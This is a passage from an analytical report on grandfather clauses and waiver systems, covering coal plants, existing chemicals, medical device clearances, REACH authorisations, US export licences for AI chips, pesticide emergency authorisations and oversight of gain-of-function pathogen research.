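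Three other influences on plant lifetimes had little to do with the exemption. Linn and McCormack (2017), in *The Roles of Energy Markets and Environmental Regulation*, attribute nearly all coal retirements between 2005 and 2015 to electricity consumption and gas prices. In the worked example, cheap gas brought the cost of a new plant back below 60. Price regulation, by contrast, can prolong a plant's life. Marginal Revolution's *Regulated Markets Are Slow to Handle Change* (2026) explains that a utility may charge customers only for plants that are "used and useful", which gives it a reason to tell the regulator that an old coal plant is still viable. Government money can also keep old plants running. ENR's *EPA Rolls Back Pollutant Rules for Mercury and Air Toxins* reports that the Energy Department plans to spend $175 million upgrading six coal plants, one of which has run since 1974.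 The presidential exemptions from newer air pollution rules in 2025 and 2026 are also separate from the old exemption.

### The defence of the exemption

Supporters of the exemption can point out that old plants still faced limits on pollution. States set their own limits, though usually looser ones, and from 1995 a federal trading programme required the largest plants to hold a permit for every ton of sulfur dioxide they emitted. From 2000 the programme also covered most other coal plants, old and new. *Impacts of the Clean Air Act on the Power Sector from 1938-1994* finds that plants in areas with poor air quality suffered large and lasting productivity losses under the act, but only if they dated from before 1963. Bialek and colleagues also found that the exemption mattered less where state rules were strict.

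Congress also had a sound economic reason not to require scrubbers everywhere in 1977, since retrofitting usually costs more than including the equipment in the original design. But that argument weakens with time, as Shavell noted, and it does not justify rebuilding a plant at several times its original cost to keep its exemption. *Struggling for Context* (Oren, 2016) reviews a book by Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke that treats the exemption as the "tragic flaw" of the 1970 act. The evidence fits a narrower criticism, that Congress failed to set an end date for an exemption that was defensible in the 1970s. The trading programme shows that Congress could regulate old plants when it chose to, and because owners had to pay for each ton every plant emitted, they gained less by keeping a dirty one.

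### Chemicals already on the market

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required firms to notify EPA before making a new chemical but let them go on making existing ones without review. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, puts the number of existing chemicals at about 62,000. The exemption covered the substance rather than a particular factory or quantity, so a firm could start making a chemical on EPA's list decades later, in any amount and in most cases for a new purpose, without asking the agency. EPA added new chemicals to the list once production began, and the list eventually passed 85,000.

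To restrict an existing chemical, EPA had to show an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome remedy. In 1989, after ten years of work, it banned most uses of asbestos. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban two years later in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, partly because the agency had not adequately considered milder measures. By GAO's count, EPA restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals in the law's first three decades and required testing of about 200. Makers of new chemicals faced a lighter version of the bias Peter Huber described, since EPA could stop them before production began but often had little safety data to justify doing so.

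Congress rewrote the law in 2016 with the Lautenberg Act, which dropped the least-burdensome test. EPA must now decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering costs, which it considers only when choosing a remedy. It must also reach a decision on each new chemical before production starts. For existing chemicals, the act set deadlines of about three years per evaluation and required EPA to have evaluations of at least 20 high-priority chemicals under way by the end of 2019. Firms had to report which listed chemicals they had recently made or imported, which reduced the number counted as in active use to roughly 40,000.

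By January 2025 EPA had evaluated 14 existing chemicals, and it had begun too few others for the total in 2026 to exceed a few dozen. At 20 every three years, reviewing 40,000 would take 6,000 years. That figure exaggerates the danger, because many of these chemicals are probably harmless and EPA can set them aside as low priorities. Still, although the reform gave EPA the power to end an exemption, it did not make review a condition of staying on the market, so a chemical that EPA has not reached remains in use by default.

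### Medical devices that inherit an exemption

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 generally let devices already on sale stay on the market. Those devices also became the first templates for the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) "substantially equivalent" route, which let new devices share the exemption. This reduced the bias against new devices, but it also meant that the exempt group could keep growing.

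A manufacturer may also compare its device with one that the FDA cleared by an earlier comparison, so small differences can accumulate over many steps even though each new device resembles the last. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip*, traced the ancestry of a hip implant that its maker recalled in 2010 and found 95 earlier devices spanning more than five decades. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, concluded in 2011 that a new device's equivalence to devices never reviewed for safety could not establish that it was safe. It recommended replacing the system, but the FDA kept it.

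Devices cleared as equivalent account for a large share of serious recalls, but that share means little without a recall rate for each route to market. In *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) counted 80 serious recalls of such devices between 2005 and 2009, and 21 of devices that had passed full review. The law professor Ralph Hall replied that more than 99.5% of clearances led to no serious recall. The FDA cleared some 3,000 devices a year by equivalence and approved a few dozen new ones by full review, so recalls per device were probably higher under full review. But full review handles the riskiest products, such as heart valves, so a higher recall rate there does not show that the review fails.

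Comparing devices within the equivalence route is more informative. Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, found that a device whose manufacturer had relied on a seriously defective predecessor was about six times as likely to face a serious recall itself as one with a sound predecessor. Part of the gap may exist because some kinds of device are more hazardous than others. Even so, the result suggests that a new device can carry over its predecessor's faults along with its exemption, and that the FDA could reduce the danger by barring manufacturers from using recalled devices as predecessors.

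## How waiver boards decide, and what their approval rates show

A grandfather clause applies automatically, but a waiver requires a request and a decision, so the amount of restricted activity that continues under waivers depends on who applies as well as on how strict the board is. A waiver system's approval rate, which critics often cite, depends heavily on which cases reach the board and on how officials count the cases they send back.

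Three systems illustrate the problem. REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, bans listed substances of very high concern after a set date unless a firm obtains authorisation for a particular use. US rules require a licence to export certain goods, software and technology, including advanced AI chips. In an emergency, EU pesticide law lets a member state authorise a product that farmers could not otherwise use.

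### The steps of a request

Applicants are usually the people who want to continue the restricted activity. Under REACH, a manufacturer, an importer or a firm that uses the substance may apply, and a supplier can apply on behalf of its customers. Exporters apply for US export licences, and growers or pesticide makers ask their national authority for emergency authorisations. Workers, beekeepers and others who would bear the risk can at most send comments.

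Under REACH, a firm can qualify by showing that it adequately controls the risk, except for substances with no known safe level, such as the cancer-causing chromium(VI) compounds that metal platers use. For those, it must show that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. The legal test for pesticides allows limited use for up to 120 days against a danger that "cannot be controlled by any other reasonable means" (quoted in Streissl, 2025, *Emergency Authorization Protocols and Related Public Consultation*).

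The Entity List names foreign parties that the US government considers a risk to its security or foreign policy. Officials start from a presumption of denial for requests to sell to most of these parties, but they review requests involving two large Chinese firms, the telecoms maker Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, case by case.

The party with the burden of proof should lose when the evidence is unclear. Under REACH, the applicant has that burden, though officials do not always enforce it. In 2019 the EU's General Court annulled an authorisation for lead chromate pigments because the European Commission had granted it despite remaining doubts about whether alternatives existed. A presumption of denial similarly puts the burden on a US exporter.

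The applicant also supplies most of the evidence, and the officials who check it may not see everything the government knows. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State advise the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that issues licences for goods with both civilian and military uses. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), the bureau kept its background reports on foreign buyers on a classified website that few staff at Defense and Energy could open. Officials sometimes recommended denying a licence just to start the dispute procedure, in which the bureau would share the information.

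Expert advisers often don't make the final decision. For each REACH application, one committee of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) gives an opinion on the risk and another on the economic case. The Commission then decides after consulting member states. Britain now has its own version, in which the Health and Safety Executive advises and ministers decide, according to the UK government's *Authorisation decisions*. In the US system, each department makes its own recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee and then, if necessary, to a more senior one. In fiscal 2023, the first committee reviewed 614 cases, fewer than 2% of the total, and 45 went on to the second.

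An approval usually has conditions and an end date. US export licences generally last four years. A REACH authorisation runs for a review period set by the Commission, and the holder must apply again well before it ends. A firm that files on time under REACH, whether for a first authorisation or a renewal, may carry on until the Commission decides, so it benefits from a slow decision, whereas a US exporter cannot ship until the licence arrives.

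A refused applicant can usually appeal. Export licence appeals stay within the Commerce Department, while REACH authorisation appeals go to the EU courts. Approvals are harder for objectors to challenge. It took a member state, Sweden, to bring the lead chromate case, and campaigners against emergency pesticide authorisations had to start in the Belgian courts.

### Why most requests succeed

Applying takes time and money, so a firm that expects a refusal usually does not apply. *BIS Best Data Practices*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, makes this point about US export licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announces its licensing policy for each party when it adds that party to the Entity List, so exporters know in advance which requests are likely to succeed. The bureau's own review of licensing for China, *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls*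 (2024), acknowledges that exporters therefore mostly submit the stronger cases.

Weak cases also drop out after filing. The State Department, which licenses arms exports, approved about 82% of nearly 3,000 applications to export to South Korea over three years and denied only three. It returned almost all the rest as incomplete or needing more information, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Denied Just 3 Korea Export Applications Over Last 3 Years* (2025). Some requests never enter the statistics, because the Bureau of Industry and Security returns an application unregistered if it is too defective to process and officials cannot reach the applicant.

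The applications that remain are hard to refuse, partly because the applicant knows more than the board. A plating firm knows which substitutes it has tried and how they failed, and a regulator can rarely repeat the trials. An official who suspects that a substitute would work has to dispute the firm's test results, often without comparable data.

A refusal also harms an identifiable party, whereas the risk from an approval is spread over people who may never learn of it. In a July 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council, a trade group, 36% of companies put their losses from delayed licences at tens of millions of dollars or more (Zheng, 2026, *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*). The results come from only 31 firms, which have an interest in faster approvals. The people whom a diverted component might one day harm could not be surveyed in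 the same way.

Conditions can resolve this conflict, since the applicant keeps its business and the board can point to a safeguard. But a count of approvals doesn't distinguish licences with strict conditions from those with none. Defense Department officials told GAO of seven licences from which the bureau had removed conditions after the agencies had agreed on them. The bureau acknowledged five of these and said the conditions were redundant or did not apply. The officials had discovered the removals only when they looked up old cases as precedents. Conditions also need checking after the goods have shipped. In fiscal 2025 the bureau made 1,786 such checks, when it was processing about 30,000 applications a year.

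A high approval rate may also result from good screening. If the rules are clear, firms with weak cases don't apply, officials return incomplete applications, and most of the remaining applications deserve approval. Alan Estevez, then head of the bureau, told Congress that approvals for China "are not loopholes in our controls", as Shepardson reported for Reuters. Some of the requests were trivial. After the US extended its rules in 2020 to foreign-made goods bound for Huawei, suppliers needed permission to provide office furniture and exercise equipment.

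Other governments report similar approval rates, so the pattern does not depend on one lenient agency. Britain approved 95% of the applications it decided for standard individual export licences in 2024, even though its 600 refusals were about twice the usual number, according to Cooley's *UK Government Unveils 2024 Export Control Trends* (2025). EU countries reported 18,549 individual licences and 487 denials that year for goods with civilian and military uses, according to the European Commission.

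An audit also supports the defence. The Commerce Department's inspector general (OIG, 2024) judged the bureau's review adequate to reduce the risk of improper approvals for China. The auditors examined 76 of 17,801 approved applications and found none that broke the rules, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. If they chose the 76 at random, the true error rate could still be as high as about 4%, or nearly 700 licences. They also checked only whether officials followed the rules, not whether the approved exports did harm.

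### What the approval rate leaves out

Suppose 100 firms use a substance in equal amounts when a ban takes effect. The share of use that continues is then the share of firms that apply for a waiver multiplied by the approval rate.

| Firms that apply, out of 100 | Approval rate | Continued share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9% |
| 90 | 90% | 81% |
| 90 | 50% | 45% |

The first two boards have the same approval rate, but nine times as much use continues under the second. The third board refuses half of its applicants, yet five times as much use continues under it as under the first. In the first case, the ban itself causes most of the reduction in use, because 90 firms stop without applying for a waiver.

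Approval rates leave out activity that never needs a waiver. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*, firms exported $8.5 billion of goods under its licences that year and $18.2 billion under licence exceptions, which are class exemptions that let them ship without a licence.

Small differences in boards' approval rates compound when waivers must be renewed. If a board approves a share *r* of the remaining holders in each round and nobody new enters, the share left after *n* rounds is *rⁿ*. After ten rounds, about 60% of the original holders remain at a 95% approval rate, compared with about 11% at 80%. Ten rounds take a decade if waivers last one year and forty years if they last four, so the length of a waiver can matter as much as the approval rate.

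Rounds are usually not independent, because a firm with a strong case this time will probably have one next time. If 95 of 100 holders always pass and five always fail, the first round approves 95% and those 95 holders stay indefinitely. The formula, which assumes independent rounds, therefore overstates the decline when strong cases stay strong. If the board becomes stricter as substitutes improve, the decline is faster than the formula predicts.

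New waivers can fully offset the decline in the number of holders. If 95% of holders renew and five new firms obtain waivers in each round, a group of 100 stays at 100. Imports can maintain a stock of guns in the same way.

### Counts from three systems

Official figures give a clear approval rate only for US export licences. For the other two systems, the available totals count requests or approvals, but not both.

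| System and period | Requests | Approved | Refused | Returned or withdrawn | Are most requests approved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REACH authorisations, to June 2025 | 585 uses | no total | some | some | Not settled by these counts |
| US export licences, fiscal 2023 | 37,943 | 32,365 | 580 | 4,998 | Yes: 85%, or 98% without returned cases |
| US licences involving Chinese parties on the Entity List, 2018–2023 | 3,934 | 2,641 | 1,293, including revoked and returned cases | counted with refusals | Yes by number (67%), no by value (38%) |
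| US export licences, 2025 | about 30,500 | no total | no total | no total | Not settled by these counts |
| EU emergency pesticide authorisations, 2017–2021 | no total | 593–660 a year | no total | no total | Not settled by these counts |

### Chemicals under REACH

For REACH, the number of substances firms applied to use is more informative than the approval rate would be. By June 2025, firms had applied to use only 32 of the 59 listed substances, according to *Authorisation and Restrictions*, by an ECHA official (Doyle, 2025). The 27 substances without applications are the best evidence that the law led to substitution, because firms that could replace a substance had no reason to pay for an application. They are not proof, since some may have had few European users to begin with, and REACH exempts certain uses.

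Chromium(VI) is the opposite case, with 55% of the 585 uses (including renewals) that firms had applied for. ECHA's latest five-year report covers about 230 applications, nearly 90% of them for chromium(VI), according to CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations*. The consultancy attributes a severe backlog to a ruling by the EU's highest court, after which firms that had relied on their suppliers' applications began to file their own. The ruling split a few broad applications into many narrow ones, so the number of applications rose much faster than the amount of chromium in use.

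A range of uses can pass the test. On February 20, 2026, the European Commission allowed a Portuguese firm to use chromium trioxide in plating plastic for cars (European Commission, 2026) and granted part of a Romanian firm's request to use it on parts for coffee machines and bathrooms (European Commission, 2026). An approval rate normally counts a partial grant as an approval, however much of the request the Commission turned down.

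Some applications are refused or withdrawn. The European Commission's list of decisions includes an application that the firm Plastic Planet withdrew in July 2023. Applications for lead chromate also failed, according to CDX, a compliance-data service. Withdrawals are hard to interpret, because a firm may give up after an unfavourable opinion, which is in effect a refusal, or because it has found a substitute, which is what the law is meant to achieve.

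CDX also reports that a single Commission decision in 2026 extended many chromium authorisations to July 1, 2030. Extending them as a group gives up much of the case-by-case scrutiny that justifies a waiver system, but it also relieves a backlog that was already delaying that scrutiny. ECHA has meanwhile worked on a proposal to restrict certain chromium(VI) compounds directly. ACUS recommends this approach when an agency grants many similar waivers.

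### US export licences and AI chips

In fiscal 2023 the bureau approved 85% of the applications it processed, returned 13% and denied 2%. Excluding returned cases, the approval rate was 98%. For China, CSET calculates that the bureau approved an average of about 92% of applications from 2018 to 2022 excluding returned cases, and 73% including them. Both ways of counting are reasonable, because a returned application stops the export for the moment, but the firm can correct the file and try again.

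Totals also combine harmless goods with sensitive ones. CSET notes that officials approve low-sensitivity items quickly and rarely license the most sensitive ones, and that the bureau does not publish application data by sensitivity. A rise in the overall approval rate could therefore mean that officials had become more lenient, or only that more exporters had applied to ship ordinary parts.

From 2018 to 2023 the bureau approved 67% of licence applications involving Chinese parties on the Entity List, but the approved ones made up only 38% of the total value, $335 billion of about $880 billion. The bureau warns that exporters estimate these values over the whole life of a licence and often ship less than they ask for. Applications rose from 5 in 2018 to 1,751 in 2021 as the government listed more firms, including Huawei and SMIC. Much of the trade covered by these applications had not needed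 a licence before, so controls were tighter than in 2018 despite the high approval rate.

The Bureau of Industry and Security claims to have ended "rubber-stamping" under the second Trump administration. Its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* contrasts more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List under President Biden with 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. That is a fall from about 44 a month to fewer than two. But the comparison is partisan and omits the number of applications, so it doesn't show whether the approval rate fell.

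The bureau first tightened its rules for AI chips, then loosened them. In 2025 it began requiring licences to export Nvidia's H20 and equivalent chips. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) explains that in January 2026 the bureau moved some advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, for exporters that meet security, testing and production criteria. A looser test tends to attract more applications and improve each one's chances. Suppose that under the old test firms applied for 10 of 100 possible sales and officials approved half, and that under the new one they apply for 60 and officials approve 90%. The approval rate would less than double, but approved sales would rise from 5 to 54. The bureau's licensing figures for 2025 do not separate AI chips from other goods, so they cannot show how large the actual effects were.

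Delays have further complicated the figures. The bureau processed about 20% fewer applications in 2025 than in fiscal 2023, and the average processing time rose from 38 days to 62. Industry data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026) show that chip licences, including those for exports to allies such as Canada and Japan, took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025. According to a July letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20% of its staff, and officials were holding routine applications indefinitely despite a 90-day legal limit.

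The bureau replies in its annual report that its average of 62 days is well within the limit and close to the 2024 average of 60, despite a 43-day government shutdown. Both accounts can be true, because the average covers only completed applications. In Zheng's survey, 31% of companies had licence applications that had been pending for one to two years. Neither the average nor the approval rate includes these cases, although they have the effect of a refusal for the exporter.

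Staffing was a problem before 2025 too. GAO found that the bureau processed 53% more licence applications in 2023 than in 2013, while the division that handles them had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. A short-staffed board can approve applications faster with less scrutiny or let them wait, and only the first raises the number of approvals.

A refusal also achieves little if the buyer can get the same item elsewhere. In the trade group's survey, 82% of companies said their pending licences covered items with comparable foreign alternatives. They have an obvious reason to say so, but Congress has required officials to consider foreign availability since 1969. Where the companies are right, refusals send buyers to other suppliers, and the restricted activity continues without appearing in the licensing figures. A low continued share among US exporters would then overstate the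 effect of the controls.

Better data exist but may not become public. A new law requires the bureau to report to Congress each year on applications involving listed parties in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, giving the item, its value and the outcome. The report is exempt from public disclosure, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Should Weigh Impact of New BIS Licensing Transparency Law* (2025).

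### Emergency authorisations of pesticides

EU member states granted between 593 and 660 emergency pesticide authorisations a year from 2017 to 2021, according to Carisio, Delso and Tosi (2024). These totals include products that only lacked permission for use on a particular crop, so they overstate the use of banned substances. They also leave out refused requests, so they can't be used to calculate an approval rate.

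Carisio and colleagues found that 12% of the authorisations ran for longer than EU rules allow and that member states had granted 37% repeatedly. A 120-day limit does little to end a use if the same government can authorise it again the next season. Repeated grants weaken the claim that each case is an emergency, and a farmer who expects another authorisation has less reason to try something else. They do not prove abuse, however, since a pest can return every year and farmers may still have no other way to control it.

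The main question in each case is therefore whether alternatives exist. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has developed a protocol for emergency authorisations of insecticides that requires assessors to consider alternative treatments, as described in its *Training on the evaluation of emergency authorisations of pesticides*. This could make national decisions more consistent, but the government granting the exemption would still often be close to the farmers who want it, while some of the harm to bees and water may fall across the border.

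In January 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-162/21 that member states cannot use the emergency power to allow seed treatments that EU law has expressly prohibited, so national authorities must refuse such applications however strong the applicant's case is. The case concerned Belgium, which had allowed growers to use seeds treated with neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides that harm bees, although the EU had banned the outdoor use of those seeds.

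Governments have to apply the ruling, and PAN Europe, the campaign group that helped bring the case, argues in *EU Court of Justice ruling C-162/21 on emergency authorisations not implemented* that they have not. It also argues that the Commission's 2021 guidance had given governments more room to exempt banned pesticides. In reply to a question put to it in October 2023, the Commission said that it was following up on authorisations granted after the ruling and had reminded governments to withdraw earlier ones. The counts by Carisio and colleagues end in 2021, too early to show whether the ruling has reduced the use of banned pesticides.

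## Review boards for dangerous pathogen research

Exporters, chemical firms and pesticide makers apply directly to the officials who grant waivers. In US pathogen research, by contrast, the agency that wants to fund an experiment has usually decided whether to send it to a review board. A board can therefore be strict about every case it reviews and still have little effect if the agency refers few experiments to it.

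Gain-of-function research changes a biological agent so that it acquires a new or stronger ability. The dispute is about a small part of this work, in which scientists make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, which means an accident or theft could start a pandemic. They do it to learn how pathogens cause disease and which natural changes to watch for. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found broad agreement about the dangers but not about the benefits. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed said the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. None of the literature GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that had definitely come from such research. Some of it raised the possibility that COVID-19 had, and one of the eight experts was sure that it had.

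### The 2014 pause and its exceptions

In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories earlier that year, the US government paused new funding for experiments reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the respiratory route (U.S. Government, 2014). The pause did not cover computer modelling, work on isolated genes, or most testing of natural strains. The government stopped covered work it was funding under contract, but asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily.

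The head of a funding agency could grant an exception by finding in writing that the research was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". A scientist seeking an exception first contacted the official who managed the grant. Agency staff then judged whether the pause applied and whether the experiment might meet the standard for an exception. Only requests that passed this review went to the agency head.

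The process had more steps at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on the risks of biological research, recorded them in its *Meeting Minutes* (2014). A case went from the grant's manager to an internal committee, then to the director's office of NIAID, the NIH institute for infectious diseases, and finally to the NIH director. NIH also consulted its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and notified the White House. A NIAID official told the board that the only exceptions he knew of so far concerned public health, such as developing animal models of MERS and SARS for work on treatments.

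There are two counts of the affected projects, an early provisional one and a later total. In November 2014 the government said that NIH had "initially identified" 18 projects that might fall under the pause and had asked the scientists to check. It warned that the number could change, and the NIAID official also described it as in flux, since grantees had about 90 days to submit evidence. The NIH director later gave a total of 21 affected projects, 10 of which received exceptions. The net increase of three could reflect removals as well as additions.

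On the later figures, 48% of the affected projects received exceptions. Dividing the 10 exceptions by the original count of 18 projects gives 56%, but that combines figures from two stages of the process. Neither percentage is an approval rate, because some scientists may never have asked for an exception.

Both counts also depend on agencies' judgements about their own work. An internal board at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) decided that none of the agency's projects fell under the pause. The Department of Agriculture reached the same conclusion about its avian influenza research, reasoning that its scientists worked with poultry rather than mammals. The department's conclusion follows from the wording of the pause and may well have been right. But when Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, questioned the CDC's conclusion at the NSABB meeting, he had to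 rely on the agency's description of its projects.

### Four referrals under P3CO

In December 2017 HHS ended the pause and adopted a permanent review system called P3CO ("potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight"). It applied to proposals expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Broadly, this is a pathogen that could already spread widely and cause serious disease and that scientists have made more transmissible or virulent.

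Outside scientists first judged whether a proposal had scientific merit. The funding agency then decided whether the proposal met the definition. If it did, the agency sent it to a departmental review group with an analysis of its risks and benefits and a plan for reducing the risks. The group could find the work acceptable, ask for changes or find it unacceptable, and the agency acted on that advice. By its own account, HHS had reviewed only four projects this way.

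| Year referred | Project | Finding on the enhanced-pathogen work | What NIAID did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne transmission of an avian influenza virus | Acceptable with changes | Released the funds in 2019 |
| 2018 | Transmissibility of avian influenza in mammals | Acceptable with changes | Released the funds in 2019 |
| 2019 | Group of influenza research centres | Unacceptable as proposed | Funded only the other parts |
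| 2024 | Undisclosed | Unacceptable as proposed | Funded nothing |

The approval rate is 50% if the 2019 case counts as a refusal and 75% if it counts as a partial grant. There are too few cases to infer much about the group's general standards from either figure. HHS's accounts of the individual decisions suggest that the group took its task seriously. For the two projects it accepted, the group concluded that no safer method could answer the same question equally well, and NIAID wrote the recommended changes into the terms of the awards.

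Both accepted projects had passed scientific review in 2013, but NIAID moved their funding to other work when the 2014 pause began. NIAID sent the group only two other projects, one in 2019 and one in 2024.

### What a board never sees

The number of projects a board stops depends on how many are referred to it as well as on how often it refuses. Suppose 50 proposals deserve review. If the funding agency refers four and the board refuses half of them, the board stops two. A more lenient board that saw all 50 and refused 10% would stop five. In the waiver systems for chemicals and exports, the totals similarly depend on how many firms apply, but a firm that does not apply normally has to stop, whereas a scientist whose proposal the agency did not refer could go ahead with federal money.

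The small number of referrals could have explanations other than officials hiding dangerous work. The definition was narrow, and perhaps hardly any proposals met it. Some scientists may also have stopped proposing such experiments after the pause, in which case the policy reduced their number without the board refusing any. Or NIAID's staff may have read the definition too narrowly. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need to know which borderline proposals the staff considered and why they did not refer them.

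GAO's audits support the concern about inconsistent referral, though they do not show how many projects officials missed. In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS adopt standard terms for identifying proposals that need departmental review, and that it tell the public more about who sat on the review group and how members applied the criteria. HHS had done neither by December 2025, although it and other departments had carried out 49 of GAO's 58 recommendations on the safety and security of pathogen research over the previous decade.

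The 2026 audit was more favourable about the rest of the process, finding that HHS agencies generally had procedures in line with national biosafety guidance for assessing the pathogen, the experiment and the precautions. But HHS reported the number of higher-risk projects and the measures taken to make them safer only within the government. GAO recommended publishing such information where appropriate, and HHS neither agreed nor disagreed.

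Some critics think the people who ran the system were too close to the research. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now and favours strict limits, blames decisions by NIAID's leaders for two decades in which risky work went ahead with little reflection (Wain-Hobson, 2026). His commentary on the latest policy is opinion rather than an audit, but the structure of P3CO gives it some support, because the institute that had already found a proposal scientifically worthwhile also decided whether others should examine its dangers.

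Virologists have also complained that the process held up useful research. At the NSABB meeting in 2014, Mark Denison, a coronavirus researcher at Vanderbilt University, said that the pause affected few laboratories, but affected them heavily. Scientists then had no good animal model of MERS, which was causing outbreaks in the Middle East, and he argued that they needed gain-of-function methods to create one. The board voted 20 to one for a statement that, among other things, urged a fast procedure for exceptions.

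The record supports the complaint about delays. The government had planned a 12-month process, but the pause lasted more than three years. The two projects accepted under P3CO waited over four years for their funds, and reviewers eventually judged that the work was worth doing with changes. It is harder to say how much the public lost through the delay, because GAO's experts disagreed about whether such research leads to treatments.

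The two criticisms are compatible, since an agency can refer too few proposals and also take too long over those it does refer. Slow review gives staff and scientists a reason to interpret the definition narrowly, because referral may delay a project by years.

### Executive Order 14292

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a new policy on dangerous gain-of-function research and a suspension of federal funding in the meantime. NIH carried out the suspension in June. The Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky 'gain of function' research 'effective immediately'* reported that the agency would end all funding for such grants. But according to the notice, which the University of Maine quoted to its researchers, NIH would terminate support only for projects by foreign bodies in "countries of concern" or in countries without adequate oversight, and would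 suspend the rest at least until the new policy was in force.

NIH required the scientists it funded to review their own projects and report by the end of June, so the people who stood to lose their funding made the first judgment about which projects to suspend. That judgment also depended on a definition open to dispute. The 2014 pause had named three kinds of virus, but the 2025 order covered work that made any disease-causing agent more harmful or more transmissible, if the consequences for society could be significant. Scientists and officials could disagree about how significant the consequences had to be and how likely a change had to be before the definition applied. John Steel of Emory University had anticipated this problem in 2014, when he urged the government to restrict only gain-of-function work "of concern".

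The suspension applied even to projects already under way, which a grandfather clause would have exempted. It also put the burden of delay on the scientists, much as US export licensing puts it on exporters.

### The policy of July 2026

The government issued the new policy on July 20, 2026, and NIH announced it eight days later. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The prohibition applies to federal funding. Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), agencies may not support work with a biological agent if the work could seriously harm society and seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making the agent more harmful or transmissible, helping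 it overcome vaccines or treatments, and recreating an agent that no longer exists in nature.

A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could lead to one of these outcomes with what experts would consider a "non-trivial likelihood". An agency may fund it only after a review by a single independent third-party body. A proposal goes through the following steps:

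1. The scientist declares in writing whether the work falls into either category, and the institution certifies the declaration.
2. If it may do so, the scientist and a committee at the institution make an initial analysis of its risks and benefits.
3. If the agency is considering funding the work, they prepare a full assessment and a plan to keep it out of the prohibited category.
4. The independent body makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable, and the agency decides.

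The new body confirms that a project falls outside the prohibition. It cannot excuse a project from the prohibition, so it is not strictly a waiver board. The 2014 procedure for urgent exceptions has no direct successor. Agencies can ask for a 30-day review in a declared emergency or where the research is critical to national security, but the faster review does not change what the policy prohibits. However, under a footnote to the definition, reviewers are meant to weigh a project's contribution to vaccines and other medical countermeasures against the harm it might do. A project's supporters can therefore argue that its benefits keep it out of the prohibited category, which is close to arguing for a waiver.

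The policy also addresses the referral problem by allowing, but not requiring, the independent body to audit up to 25% of the declarations in which scientists say that their work is in neither category. In the earlier example, 46 of the 50 proposals never reached the board. Auditing a quarter of those would add 11 or 12 cases to the four that the agency referred, almost quadrupling the number reviewed, assuming that auditors recognise the cases that need review.

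Penalties strengthen the incentive to declare. An institution that makes a false declaration can lose its federal research funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. A scientist who discovers that work in progress may have entered the prohibited category must stop at once and notify the agency within 24 hours. The same penalties could lead cautious institutions to submit harmless projects, which would lengthen the review queue.

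The independent body must publish its members' names and report its recommendations every year, so outsiders should learn more than they did under P3CO, but it still only advises. U.S. Congress' *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a Senate bill, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board by law. GAO describes the proposed board as independent and says it would approve federal funding as well as review it. Such a board could block funding that an agency wanted to give.

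Privately funded research remains the largest gap. An institution that takes federal life-science money must report dangerous work that it does with other funds, but the policy does not ban that work. The policy only encourages institutions with no federal money to follow similar procedures, although failing to do so may count against them if they later apply for federal funds. The government acknowledges that a complete ban would need legislation. If some of the prohibited work moved to private laboratories, federal figures would overstate the decline in that work.

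### Reactions, and the wait for guidance

Scientists disagree about how strict the policy will be. Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter controls, said it could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to a news story excerpted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). In the same story, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, said she thought the government meant to discourage all infectious-disease research. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), other specialists warned that restricting carefully regulated work could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

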